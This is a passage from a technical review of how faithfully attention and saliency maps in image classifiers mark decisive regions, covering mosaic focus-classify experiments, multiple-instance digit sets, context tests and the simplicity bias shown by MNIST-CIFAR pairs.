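The 67% is also the lowest FT possible for a perfectly accurate three-class model that passes only its top segment to the classifier. The highest-scoring background segment in a mosaic is independent of the label, so an answer based on it can be right in at most $1/k$ of all mosaics, where $k$ is the number of equally likely classes. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed $\mathrm{FT} + 1/k$. With ten classes, a perfectly accurate model of this kind would need an FT of at least 90%.

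In the second error mode, the focus network is too simple for the task. No straight line separates the background points from the foreground points, so a linear focus network cannot reach 100% FT. The classification network learns to compensate for the focus network's mistakes, and the model again reached 100% accuracy with only about 67% FT.

In the third, the classification network can classify a blend correctly, so the focus network doesn't need to improve. Suppose each segment is a single number, all nine weights are 1/9, and the background values vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The eight background segments then add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8}/9 = 0.31$ to the blend. Two foreground classes that are 20 apart are still 2.2 apart after averaging, about seven times the noise, so they are easy to distinguish. In the six-class example by Pandey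 and colleagues, the trained model gave a background segment the highest weight for three of the classes. The model's FT of about 70% is below the 83% minimum for a perfectly accurate six-class model that passes only one segment.

### Ten variants on CIFAR-10 mosaics

For the main experiment, Pandey and colleagues used CIFAR-10 pictures as segments. The foreground picture showed a car, plane or bird, and the eight background pictures came from the other seven classes. They generated 40,000 mosaics and kept 10,000 for testing. Both networks had six convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers.

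They compared the softmax with four alternatives meant to concentrate the weights on fewer segments:

- **Entropy penalty.** The training loss includes the entropy of the weights, which is lowest when one segment has all the weight.
- **Sparsemax.** This function replaces the softmax and can set weights to exactly zero. For the scores 2, 1.5 and 0, the softmax gives weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, and sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.
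- **Spherical softmax.** Each weight is proportional to the square of the score, so the same scores give 0.64, 0.36 and 0.
- **Hard attention.** In training, the classification network processes every segment separately, and the weights determine how much each segment's loss counts. In testing, it receives only the segment with the highest weight.

Each method averaged either the pictures or features from the focus network's sixth layer. The results are averages over three runs, or two in one case.

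| Method | Accuracy, pictures averaged | FT | Segments with weight above 0.01 | Accuracy, features averaged | FT | Segments with weight above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 4.2 | 95.1% | 86.2% | 4.7 |
| Entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 3.5 | 95.4% | 83.6% | 3.6 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 1.9 | 94.2% | 85.5% | 2.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 2.6 | 95.1% | 91.3% | 4.8 |
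| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 1.3 | 74.5% | 86.5% | 1.5 |

Every FT is far above the 11% expected from random focus, so the weights carry information about which picture decides the label. But accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable the weights are. Eight of the ten variants have accuracies between 94% and 96%, while their FT ranges from 80% to 91%. With the softmax and averaged pictures, accuracy exceeds FT by 15 points, so in at least 15% of the test mosaics the model gave the right label while a distractor had the highest weight. An FT for each foreground class would show whether most of these cases involve one misjudged class, as in the first error mode, but Pandey and colleagues report only the overall figure.

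They conclude that methods designed for sparsity help, but their results only partly support this. Sparsemax and the spherical softmax raised FT by more than 11 points when the model averaged pictures. When it averaged features, sparsemax did no better than the softmax, and the spherical softmax had the highest FT even though it spread its weights the most. The entropy penalty made the weights sparser in both settings without improving FT. The choice of function evidently matters, but not simply because it makes the weights sparse.

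Pandey and colleagues also tested the ten variants on mosaics of points in a plane with three classes. For hard attention, they report 97.3% accuracy and an FT of 12.1%. These figures cannot both be right if the classifier received only the top segment, because accuracy could then be at most 12.1% + 33.3% = 45.4%. One of them is probably a mistake, or the test used a different prediction rule, so they are poor evidence against hard attention.

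### Why training tolerates a vague focus

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, explain why attention can remain vague when the labels are right. They compare three training losses. If $p_y(\cdot)$ is the probability that the classification network assigns to the correct label, the losses for one mosaic are

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\log p_y\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j x_j\Big), \qquad L_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_j \alpha_j \log p_y(x_j), \qquad L_{\text{marginal}} = -\log \sum_j \alpha_j\, p_y(x_j)$$

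Soft attention is the focus-classify model described above. The marginal loss is the exact likelihood if each weight is the probability that its segment is the decisive one.

Suppose there are three classes and the foreground segment has a weight of 0.6 in every mosaic. Under hard attention, background segments have 40% of the weight in the loss and carry no information about the label, so the average loss cannot fall below $0.4 \ln 3 = 0.44$. The minimum for the marginal loss is $-\ln(0.6 + 0.4/3) = 0.31$. Both losses can get closer to zero only if the foreground weight increases. The soft loss can approach zero even at a weight of 0.6, because the classification network can learn to recognise the foreground picture within the blend. After that, increasing the weight barely reduces the loss.

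Hard attention has the opposite problem. The foreground segment's weight starts at only about $1/m$, so the classification network learns mostly from irrelevant segments and improves slowly. Until it improves, better segment selection by the focus network does little to reduce the loss. Vashisht and Ramaswamy therefore tried training with soft attention first and hard attention afterwards.

They tested these methods on smaller training sets of 10,000 mosaics, again with cars, planes and birds as the foreground. Their measure, which is stricter than FT, is the share of mosaics in which the foreground segment's weight and the probability of the correct label are both above a threshold of 0.8.

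| Training method | Accuracy, 5 segments | Focused and correct | Accuracy, 20 segments | Focused and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 75.3% | 37.1% | 65.2% | 23.8% |
| Hard | 63.3% | 37.8% | 42.1% | 1.9% |
| Soft, then hard | 76.6% | 59.0% | 66.0% | 38.2% |
| Marginal | 77.9% | 62.0% | 71.0% | 47.2% |

With five segments, switching from soft to hard attention during training improved accuracy by about one point and the stricter measure by 22 points. Two models with almost the same accuracy can therefore have attention maps of very different quality. The advantage of this combined method was smaller on mosaics from CIFAR-100, which has many more classes. With five segments, it reached 83.2% on the stricter measure, compared with 79.2% for soft attention, but its accuracy was three points lower. With 20 segments, the two methods were equal.

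### Sets of 250 digits

In multiple-instance learning, a model learns from labels for whole sets, without labels for the items in them. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) introduced attention mechanisms to this field and argued, partly from experiments on sets of MNIST digits, that the attention weights can identify the key items. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez, 2022) measured how often they do so in unordered sets of digits.

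Each set contains 250 MNIST digits. A set is positive in the single-class task if it contains a 3, in the AND task if it contains both a 3 and a 9, and in the XOR task if it contains a 3 or a 9 but not both. In the answer key, 3s are important in all three tasks, and 9s are important in the AND and XOR tasks. The score is the AUC of the attention weights within positive sets, computed over digits instead of pixels.

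For each task, Haab and colleagues searched many network settings and chose the five with the best validation accuracy. They selected models this way because someone using attention on real data cannot check the weights against known answers. They then trained each of the five 100 times from different random starting points, and called a setting "bad" if at least a tenth of its runs had an attention AUC below 0.65.

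| Task | Mean attention AUC | Bad settings | Correlation of accuracy with attention AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single class | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | −0.03 |
| AND | 0.69 | 2 of 5 | −0.01 |
| XOR | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 0.12 |

Attention was usually informative, but selecting runs for accuracy did not rule out misleading maps. Among the most accurate tenth of runs in one XOR setting, Haab and colleagues found a difference of 0.83 between the highest and lowest attention AUC. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the lowest was at most 0.17. That model consistently gave the important digits less weight than the unimportant ones, so a reader of its map would have mistaken one group for the other.

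The design makes such failures more likely than they would be with a single planted feature. In the single-class task, each digit in a positive set has an even chance of being a 3, so about 125 of the 250 digits are 3s. A plain average over the set would reveal them, so the model can classify the set with little help from the attention weights, as in the third error mode. Haab and colleagues found similar results for other proportions, except in extreme cases such as very small sets or very rare key digits, the latter being most like a small planted feature in a large image.

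Redundancy also lowers the score of a map that is faithful to the model. A network that relies on the 20 clearest 3s and gives the others no more weight than the unimportant digits can classify the set perfectly, but its attention AUC would be only 0.58. In the AND task, the key labels 3s and 9s the same way. If a model gives 3s the highest weights and 9s the lowest, and both are equally common, the AUC is 0.5, the same as for random weights, even though the map separates the three groups perfectly. The low mean for AND may partly reflect such patterns.

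To reduce the risk of bad maps, Haab and colleagues averaged the attention weights of 20 models. Among single models, 1.3% had an attention AUC of 0.65 or below in the single-class task, 12.3% in the AND task and 11.3% in the XOR task. Averaging 20 models that shared one setting lowered these shares to 0%, 5.3% and 0%, and mixing the five settings lowered them to 0%, 6.0% and 0%. Averaging worked less well on an AND task with random four-number vectors instead of digits, where the share of bad maps fell from 69.3% to 32.0% with one setting and 15.3% with several.

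However, the averaged weights don't describe any single network. If 20 networks each rely on different 3s, the average marks all of those 3s, which helps to find the relevant digits in the data. But to understand why one particular network gave its answer, a user still has only that network's weights.

### Digit sets since 2024

More recent designs also distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) point out in *xMIL* that attention weights cannot do this, since a weight is never negative. They define a signed evidence score for each item, which may depend on the other items in the set. Others have reused the digit-set designs from their three toy experiments.

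The newest of these tests is in *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026). Its model has two attention modules that share the rest of the network. The first is trained to predict the correct label. The second is trained to keep its raw scores close to those of the first while shifting the prediction away from the correct class, so its high weights should mark evidence against the label. In the Four Bags task, the label depends on whether a set of digits contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. In Adjacent Pairs, a set is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, such as 3 and 4.

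Chraki and colleagues scored the weights by the area under the precision-recall curve, whose chance level depends on how common the relevant digits are. They ran each experiment ten times.

| Map | Evidence for, Four Bags | For and against, Four Bags | Evidence for, Adjacent Pairs | For and against, Adjacent Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 30.6 | 31.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Standard attention | 86.8 | 53.1 | 76.9 | 61.5 |
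| Standard model, tested on one digit at a time | 87.9 | 87.7 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Two attention modules | 86.8 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 84.6 |

Standard attention already finds the supporting digits well in Four Bags, and the second module doesn't improve the score for finding them. The large gain is in finding evidence against the label. For standard attention, Chraki and colleagues reverse the ranking to find this evidence, so irrelevant digits with low weights look like counter-evidence, whereas the new model has a separate map for counter-evidence. On Adjacent Pairs, the score for supporting evidence rises by nine points, but the standard deviation between runs is about six points for both models.

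In Adjacent Pairs, a 4 is evidence for the positive label only if the set also contains a 3. Both models' attention modules score each digit separately, so the same image of a 4 gets the same raw score whether or not there is a 3 in the set. The focus network of Pandey and colleagues has the same limitation, but it doesn't affect their task because a car determines the label of any mosaic it appears in.

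Tests of this kind are also becoming easier to run. The software package *milearn* (2025) includes a task with 10,000 sets of five MNIST digits, where half of the sets contain a 3, and scores how well a model finds the key digits. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (2026) adds up the attention on relevant items, and this sum is the share of map mass inside the relevance mask. It also proposes synthetic data in which the few relevant items are next to each other, like neighbouring slices of a brain scan. Researchers in tissue analysis often present attention maps as evidence, but Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues write in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (2026) that the validity of such maps "has barely been investigated".

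### From segments to pixels

A mosaic of nine CIFAR-10 pictures has 9,216 pixels but only nine attention weights. If someone enlarges the weights into a map, all 1,024 pixels of a picture get the same value. The derivative of a class score $S = g_c(\tilde{x})$ shows what such a value can reveal about single pixels. For pixel $p$ of segment $j$, when the model averages the pictures themselves with softmax weights,

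$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{j,p}} = \alpha_j\left[\frac{\partial g_c}{\partial \tilde{x}_p} + \frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial x_{j,p}}\;\nabla g_c(\tilde{x})\cdot(x_j - \tilde{x})\right]$$

As with gates that depend on the image, the second term in the brackets is the pixel's effect through the weights. The attention weight $\alpha_j$ multiplies both terms, so it scales the sensitivity of the whole segment without changing how its pixels rank against each other. When $\alpha_j$ is close to zero, small changes to any pixel in the segment usually have little effect. Large changes can still matter, as when a car replaces the unweighted bird.

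A high FT doesn't show that the model uses the object in the chosen picture, because the key counts the entire picture as foreground. For a picture of a plane, that includes the sky. A model that recognises planes by the sky around them could have a high FT, and its nine weights would look the same as those of a model that recognises them by their wings.

The mosaic also makes the task easier than producing a per-pixel map, because the segment boundaries are given and the focus network scores each segment separately. A per-pixel map needs a receptive field much larger than one pixel, so a high value at a pixel may reflect evidence in nearby pixels. Good results on mosaics are therefore weak evidence that a per-pixel map would be accurate.

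The failures are more informative about per-pixel maps. In all three error modes, a classifier compensates for a poor selection because training rewards only the correct label. A classifier trained together with a per-pixel map can do the same. If accuracy is 95% even though the highest weight is on the wrong one of nine pictures in a fifth of the mosaics, high accuracy is not enough to show that a map over thousands of pixels marks the right ones.

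## Does the map respond to context?

A learned map can mark the right pixels in every test image without responding to the rest of the image. A fixed detector of flat rectangles or 14-pixel digits could have produced the masks of Zhmoginov and colleagues, and a fixed detector of cars, planes and birds would have been enough for the mosaics of Pandey and colleagues.

In all this data, a patch's appearance is enough to tell whether it is relevant. Testing whether the map responds to context requires the same pixels to be relevant in one image and irrelevant in another.

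### The fixed-patch test

The test uses a patch $P$ and two images that are identical on $P$ but differ elsewhere. In image A, the surroundings make the patch decisive for the label, and in image B they make it irrelevant. The map's mean value on the patch is

$$g_P(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} s_i(x)$$

and the result of the test is the difference $\Delta = g_P(x^A) - g_P(x^B)$. If the map's values on the patch depend only on the pixels inside it, $\Delta$ is exactly zero, however well the map matches the relevance mask in image A. A map that responds to context in the way the task requires gives a clearly positive difference.

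Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, use the same average for related comparisons. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes, trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, and compared the average map value on the object between the two networks. They compare values because a map of zeros would pass any test that only requires low values on an irrelevant object. Another of their scores compares a region's value in a single network with and without the pasted object. The fixed-patch test keeps the network and the patch the same and changes everything around the patch.

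A nonzero difference can still have uninteresting causes. Attention weights add up to 1, so a segment with a score of 2 gets a weight of 0.73 beside a segment with a score of 1, but only 0.27 beside one with a score of 3. Its own score hasn't changed, so for attention it is better to compare the raw scores. Dividing each map by its own maximum causes the same problem. Derivatives can also change erratically, as they did in the *SmoothGrad* experiment. The test therefore needs many pairs of images, including control pairs in which the surroundings change but the patch's relevance doesn't.

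The patch also has to gain or lose relevance for the network, not only in the data, because trained networks sometimes ignore predictive content. One can check this by covering the patch in both images and recording how much the output changes. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, explain why the check should use complete images. They measure the effect of a region $D$ in the company of a set $T$ of other visible regions as

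$$\Delta_D(T) = v(T \cup D) - v(T)$$

where $v$ is the class score when the remaining regions are hidden. In their experiments, the average effect of a misleading region fell almost linearly as more of the image became visible. If a region adds 2 to the score when nothing else is visible, 0 when half of the image is visible and −1 when all of it is, a Shapley value that weights these cases equally is +0.33. The region looks helpful on average, although it lowers the score of the actual image.

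Context can come from other pixels in the image, from a separate cue, or from a bias in the training data, and each calls for a different comparison:

| Source of context | Example | Held fixed | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image | A small digit counts only beside certain other digits | Patch and network | The other pixels |
| A cue | An instruction to read the left digit | Whole image and network | The cue |
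| Dataset bias | A texture that accompanies one digit in training | Whole image | The training set, and so the network |

A map can respond to one of these and not to the others. None of the studies below runs the exact fixed-patch test on a learned map, but several are similar enough to suggest what the result would be.

### A corner digit that matters only sometimes

The best dataset for context supplied by the image comes from Kim, Glasner and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Robustness and Sensitivity using Feature Contrastive Learning*. They add a small random digit to a corner of some MNIST images. If the central digit is 0 to 4, the presence of any corner digit moves the image to a new class, 10 to 14. If the central digit is 5 to 9, the corner digit has no effect on the label. With $d$ for the central digit, $c = 1$ if $d$ is at most 4 (otherwise 0), and $q = 1$ if there is a corner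 digit (otherwise 0), the class is

$$y = d + 10\,c\,q$$

Adding a corner digit raises the class number by 10 when $c = 1$ and doesn't change it when $c = 0$. The correct map value at the corner therefore depends on the centre.

For a fixed-patch test, one can put the same small 4 in the top left corner of several images and change only the central digit. Replacing a 3 with a 7 removes the patch's relevance, while replacing a 3 with a 2 serves as a control. The following values are invented to show how three maps might score, with $\Delta$ computed from the average over each pair of central digits:

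| Map | Centre 2 | Centre 3 | Centre 7 | Centre 8 | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of small digits | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Erratic map | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Map that responds to the central digit | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The erratic map would look context-dependent to someone who compared only the images with a central 2 and a central 8.

Without a penalty on visible pixels, a learned mask could leave the corners visible in every image and leave the classifier to learn when they matter. The mask network also needs a receptive field that reaches from the corner to the centre in order to hide the corner digit when the central digit is a 7. The 11-pixel window that Zhmoginov and colleagues used on MNIST would be too small to identify the central digit from the corner. Label leakage is less of a concern than in the task of finding the smaller digit,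 because the central digit has to be visible anyway, so a mask that shows the corner only beside low digits gives the classifier no extra information.

Kim and colleagues define two quantities for each pixel $j$ of image $i$. Utility is the absolute derivative of the loss, and sensitivity is the size of the change in the embedding, the list of numbers $\phi(x)$ that the network's second-to-last layer produces:

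$$u_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial \ell(y_i, f(x_i))}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|, \qquad s_{ij} = \left\|\frac{\partial \phi(x_i)}{\partial x_{ij}}\right\|$$

Utility depends on the true label and sensitivity does not. Both are derivatives for individual images, so both can change with context.

Utility has a drawback for the fixed-patch test. With the usual classification loss, it equals

$$u_{ij} = \frac{1}{p_y}\left|\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

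where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose the derivative of $p_y$ at a corner pixel is 0.09 in two images, but $p_y$ is 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. The pixel's utility is then 0.1 in the first image and 0.9 in the second, purely because the network is wrong about the second. Comparing the derivatives of $p_y$ avoids this.

Their training method, feature contrastive learning, tries to make the network sensitive to pixels with high utility and insensitive to the rest. For each training image, it computes the utilities and makes two altered copies. One has random noise on the 256 pixels with the lowest utility, and the other has noise on the 256 pixels with the highest. An extra loss term then compares the embeddings:

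$$\ell_{\text{FCL}} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau} + \sum_{z'} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z, z')/\tau}}$$

Here $z$ is the embedding of the original image, $z^+$ is the embedding of the copy with noise on low-utility pixels, and $z'$ runs over the embeddings of the other copy and the other images in the batch. The function "sim" is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, and $\tau = 0.1$. The loss is low when noise on low-utility pixels leaves the embedding almost unchanged and noise on high-utility pixels moves it away. Because utilities fluctuate early in training, the extra term is added only after two passes through the data.

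The method shapes the network's sensitivity during training but does not output a learned map. The finished network is an ordinary classifier, so getting a map from it requires computing a gradient map afterwards.

In training, classes 0 to 9 had about 5,000 images each and classes 10 to 14 only about 50 each. The test set had equal numbers from all 15 classes. For two noisy versions of it, Kim and colleagues replaced 15% of the pixels with random greys, either anywhere in the image or mostly at pixels that vary little in the training data. These are average accuracies over ten runs:

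| Test images | Ordinary training | Feature contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| Noise anywhere | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Noise mostly at pixels that vary little | 54.7% | 69.0% |

The first row is evidence about context but not about the new method. A network that ignored the corners couldn't distinguish a 3 from a 13, so it could classify at most 10 of the 15 classes correctly, or 67%. Both networks score far above this, so ordinary training was enough for a network to use the corner digit when it matters, even with only 50 examples of each rare class.

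The large gain on noisy images is weaker evidence that the method makes sensitivity depend on context. The extra loss term exposes the network to noisy copies of the training images, which ordinary training doesn't use. On CIFAR-10 with noise anywhere, Kim and colleagues included a control network trained with noise on all pixels. Ordinary training reached 13.2%, the control 34.1%, and feature contrastive learning 37.5%. Most of the improvement there came from training with noise rather than from the choice of pixels. The MNIST experiment has no such control.

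The paper shows pictures of the average utility for each central digit, and the corners have high values only for 0 to 4. This is the desired result, but the pictures average over different images, so the contents of the corners are not held fixed and may even differ systematically between central digits. According to the paper, a corner digit is uninformative 100 out of 101 times it appears in training. With about 250 images in the rare classes, there would be about 25,000 uninformative corner digits, roughly one for every training image of a 5 to 9. If so, the presence of a corner digit is a strong hint that the central digit is 5 or higher. A dataset built for the fixed-patch test should add corner digits equally often to images of 0 to 4 and images of 5 to 9.

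### Rules with a condition

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested gradient maps and related methods on a similar task. Their images are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels containing some combination of a white letter (A or B), a 10-pixel box and a 4-pixel box, all at random positions. In one of their rules, the letter decides the label if the large box is absent. If the large box is present, the label depends only on whether the small box is present. To confirm that the network had learned the rule, they tested the network on new images of every combination and on images that differed in a single object.

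A map counted as successful if more than half of its mass was on the objects that mattered. When an image had the small box but not the large one, the letter was decisive, and most methods succeeded. When the large box was present, the letter was irrelevant, and all the methods failed. A map that marked the letter regardless of the boxes would produce this pattern. Integrated gradients, one of the best methods on simpler rules, highlighted essentially every object under every rule. Across four conditional rules, no method succeeded on every combination of objects.

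Crowding also lowers these scores, regardless of context. Even when a single object decided the label under a simple rule, its share of the map's mass dropped as more irrelevant objects appeared. The failures therefore reflect both crowding and insensitivity to context. A fixed-patch comparison would add the large box to an image and record the change in the map's mean value on the letter. The control would add the same box under a rule where the box doesn't affect the letter's relevance.

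### Context from a cue

In *A Neural Network Model of Spatial and Feature-Based Attention*, Hu and Jacobs (2025) supply the context separately from the image. They first train a small convolutional classifier, the function network, on single MNIST digits, where it reaches 92% accuracy, and then fix its weights. A second network, the context network, receives a cue such as "left" or "right" and produces gates for the function network's second convolutional layer. They train the context network using the classification errors on images with several digits.

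| Task | Function network alone | With learned gates |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits, cue gives the position | 39.67% | 93.62% |
| Three digits, cue gives the position | 24.79% | 89.44% |
| Two digits, cue gives the group (0–4 or 5–9) | 34.96% | 90.52% |

The function network alone never receives the cue. If it identified both digits perfectly and picked one at random, it would be right about half the time, so its accuracy of 39.67% suggests that the second digit also interferes with its recognition of the first. The gates remove nearly all of this loss.

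For the position tasks, this is good evidence that the gates select the correct region. The context network does not receive the image, so it can't identify the digit and pass on the answer, and the function network can't adapt to a code because its weights are fixed. If the cue for a two-digit image switches from "left" to "right", the gates over the left digit should close.

But the gates are the same for every image with the same cue. The context network has learned two settings for two digits and three for three digits. The map therefore responds to the cue but not to the image, and if only the image changes, the difference in the fixed-patch test is zero by construction.

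In the group task, each image contains one digit from 0 to 4 and one from 5 to 9, and the cue names the group to read. Here the context network also receives the image, because it has to find the target. It still doesn't need to compare the two digits. A 6 is relevant whenever the cue names the upper group, whatever digit is beside it, so two fixed detectors, one for each group, would be enough. The accuracy is also harder to interpret than in the position tasks, because a context network that receives the image could recognise the target and then choose gates that push the function network toward that answer, without restricting the gates to the target's location.

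Pictures of the gates could help rule this out, but Hu and Jacobs did not measure how well the gates match the digits. For the two-digit position task, they show one example in which 15 of the 16 channels clearly separate the two sides and one channel is bright everywhere. They describe the gates for the group task as "more chaotic", though they judge that the gates leave the other digit unattended. They smoothed and enlarged the gates for display, so the pictures are less direct than a map over the original pixels. Since the positions of the digits are known, measuring the mean gate value on each digit under each cue would provide a fixed-patch test.

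### Context from a biased dataset

A correlation in the training data can make a network depend on the background, even if the task could be solved without the background. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, planted such correlations to see whether a sensitivity map would reveal them. Their networks perform segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel instead of one label to the whole image. Each 64-by-64-pixel image shows an MNIST digit filled with one texture on a background with two others, one in the upper half and one in the lower. The textures come from a pool of 25.

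In the unbiased dataset, every texture is equally likely to appear with every digit. In the strongly biased version, a particular texture appears if and only if a particular digit does. In the weakly biased version, the texture always appears with that digit, but it also appears with the other digits as often as any other texture does. If the ten digits are equally common, about 8% of the images of other digits contain this texture, so seeing it raises the probability of the associated digit from 10% to nearly 60%.

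Hoyer and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned the correlation by running them on unbiased images. They segmented the affected digit clearly worse, and the drop was larger after training with the strong bias. The networks had therefore come to rely on the background.

Grid saliency, their method for producing the map, looks for the smallest part of the background that restores the network's original prediction for the digit. If $R$ is the digit's area, $M$ the mask over the background, and $x_M$ the image with the digit visible and the background visible only where $M$ is open, the method solves

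$$M^* = \arg\min_M\; \lambda\,\|M\|_1 + \frac{\left\|R \odot \max\left(f_c(x) - f_c(x_M),\, 0\right)\right\|_1}{\|R\|_1}$$

The first term penalizes visible background. The second penalizes any loss of confidence in class $c$ inside the digit's area, compared with the complete image. If the network can recognise the digit without the background, the mask can stay empty. The mask comes from a search after training and is not a learned map, but it shows fairly directly which pixels the model uses, because the search hides pixels and records the effect.

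The method located the planted texture well. On average, more than 90% of the mask's background mass was in the half with that texture, compared with 50% expected by chance. Three kinds of gradient map adapted to the same task stayed close to 50%. The localisation is coarse, because the mask has only 4 by 4 cells and the test measures only how much of the mass is in the correct half.

Hoyer and colleagues also averaged the map over the whole background, which is $g_P$ with the background as the patch. Grid saliency gave clearly higher averages for the digit with the planted correlation than for the other digits. Integrated gradients did too, but its averages were also high for the other digits, which makes the bias harder to recognise in practice.

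This comparison is close to the fixed-patch test but doesn't hold the background fixed. A detector that marked the planted texture beside any digit would also give a much higher average for the associated digit, because all of that digit's images contain the texture and only about 8% of the others do. A test of whether the map responds to the digit would compare only images that contain the texture. The map should mark the texture beside the associated digit, where it supports the prediction, and not beside other digits. Grid saliency also shows only supporting evidence. A bias toward 9 made the network worse at segmenting 4s, but the maps for 4 did not show the texture that counted against that digit.

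A newer experiment is less encouraging about maps in general. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added the same translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in a balanced set, and on no images in a third. Networks trained on the first set clearly used the watermark, since their AUC for telling dogs from cats fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on balanced test images. Networks trained on the balanced set scored 0.89 on both test sets.

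Clark and colleagues then computed maps for the same test images with five methods, including integrated gradients. They divided each map's mean value in the watermark's area by its mean over the image. The ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever set the network had been trained on. For networks trained on the first two sets, the watermark's presence in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% or 3%.

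The watermark got higher values in maps from networks trained without watermarks than in maps from networks trained on the balanced set. A network trained on the balanced set could legitimately use some of the watermark's pixels as suppressor pixels, which help it cancel the watermark where it covers part of an animal, but cancellation can't explain the higher values in networks trained without watermarks. The maps seem to follow the brightness and edges of the test image. Clark and colleagues also trained networks on images with inverted brightness codes, so that dark pixels had the high values. Accuracy was about the same, but for some of the methods the watermark now got lower values than the same area without it.

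These results are compatible with those of Hoyer and colleagues, whose gradient maps also failed to locate the planted texture. The method that did locate it chose its mask by hiding parts of the image and checking the prediction. Clark and colleagues tested neither this kind of method nor learned maps. Training a mask network once on the 80/20 photographs and once on the balanced ones would show whether a learned map highlights the watermark only when the watermark helps predict the label.

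## When the network ignores a planted feature: MNIST-CIFAR pairs

A network can ignore part of an image even if that part predicts the label perfectly in the training data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset that makes this easy to observe. Each image stacks an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 picture. One class pairs a 0 with a car and the other pairs a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to determine the label. The design deliberately breaks the rule that a planted feature should contain no redundant evidence, to find out which copy of the evidence a network uses.

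Shah and colleagues pad the digits with black so that both halves measure 32 by 32 pixels and a complete image is 64 by 32. They list 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 training pictures of cars and trucks, so each one presumably appears in about five training pairs.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. Shah and colleagues define the simplicity of a single-number feature as the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs for the best possible accuracy. A feature that is negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece, while a feature on which the classes alternate in five bands (a "5-slab") needs four. They don't count pieces for images, but treat the digit as simple and the vehicle as complex by analogy. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer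 Neural Networks*, attribute the use of such half-artificial datasets to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature. There is little doubt that the digits are the easier half of these pairs, since they allow 100% accuracy, while GoogLeNet, a standard convolutional network, reached 95.4% on the cars and trucks alone.

### Randomising one half

To test whether a network uses half $S$ of an image, Shah and colleagues replace that half with the same half of another image, drawn at random, and leave the other half $T$ and the label unchanged. The randomised accuracy is

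$$A_S = P\left(f(\bar{x}_S, x_T) = y\right)$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the replacement. Every half still looks realistic, but $S$ no longer predicts the label. A network that relies only on $S$ drops to 50%, because half of the replacements come from the correct class by chance. A network that ignores $S$ keeps its usual accuracy.

Shah and colleagues report the results as areas under the precision-recall curve. With two equally common classes, chance is 0.5, as it is for the AUC used so far.

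| Network | Original images | Vehicle half randomised | Digit half randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

All four networks relied on the digit and made no measurable use of the vehicle. The same was true when the digits were 1 and 4, and when the pictures showed airplanes and ships.

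A network can score perfectly with the vehicle half randomised and still use the vehicle. Suppose it computes $6d + 2c$, where $d$ and $c$ are +1 or −1 depending on the class that the digit and the vehicle indicate. Replacing a truck with a car can lower the output from 8 to 4, but the label stays the same. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the distribution of raw outputs before and after randomisation. For the vehicle half, the two distributions were nearly identical, which rules out a network like this one. The comparison would not detect a response to properties of the picture that are unrelated to the class, such as brightness, because random replacement leaves their distribution unchanged.

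They also searched for a single small perturbation that makes DenseNet121 misclassify images when added to all of them. The digit half contained 99.3% of this perturbation, which agrees with the randomisation test. The perturbation has values for each pixel, so it resembles a sensitivity map for the whole dataset.

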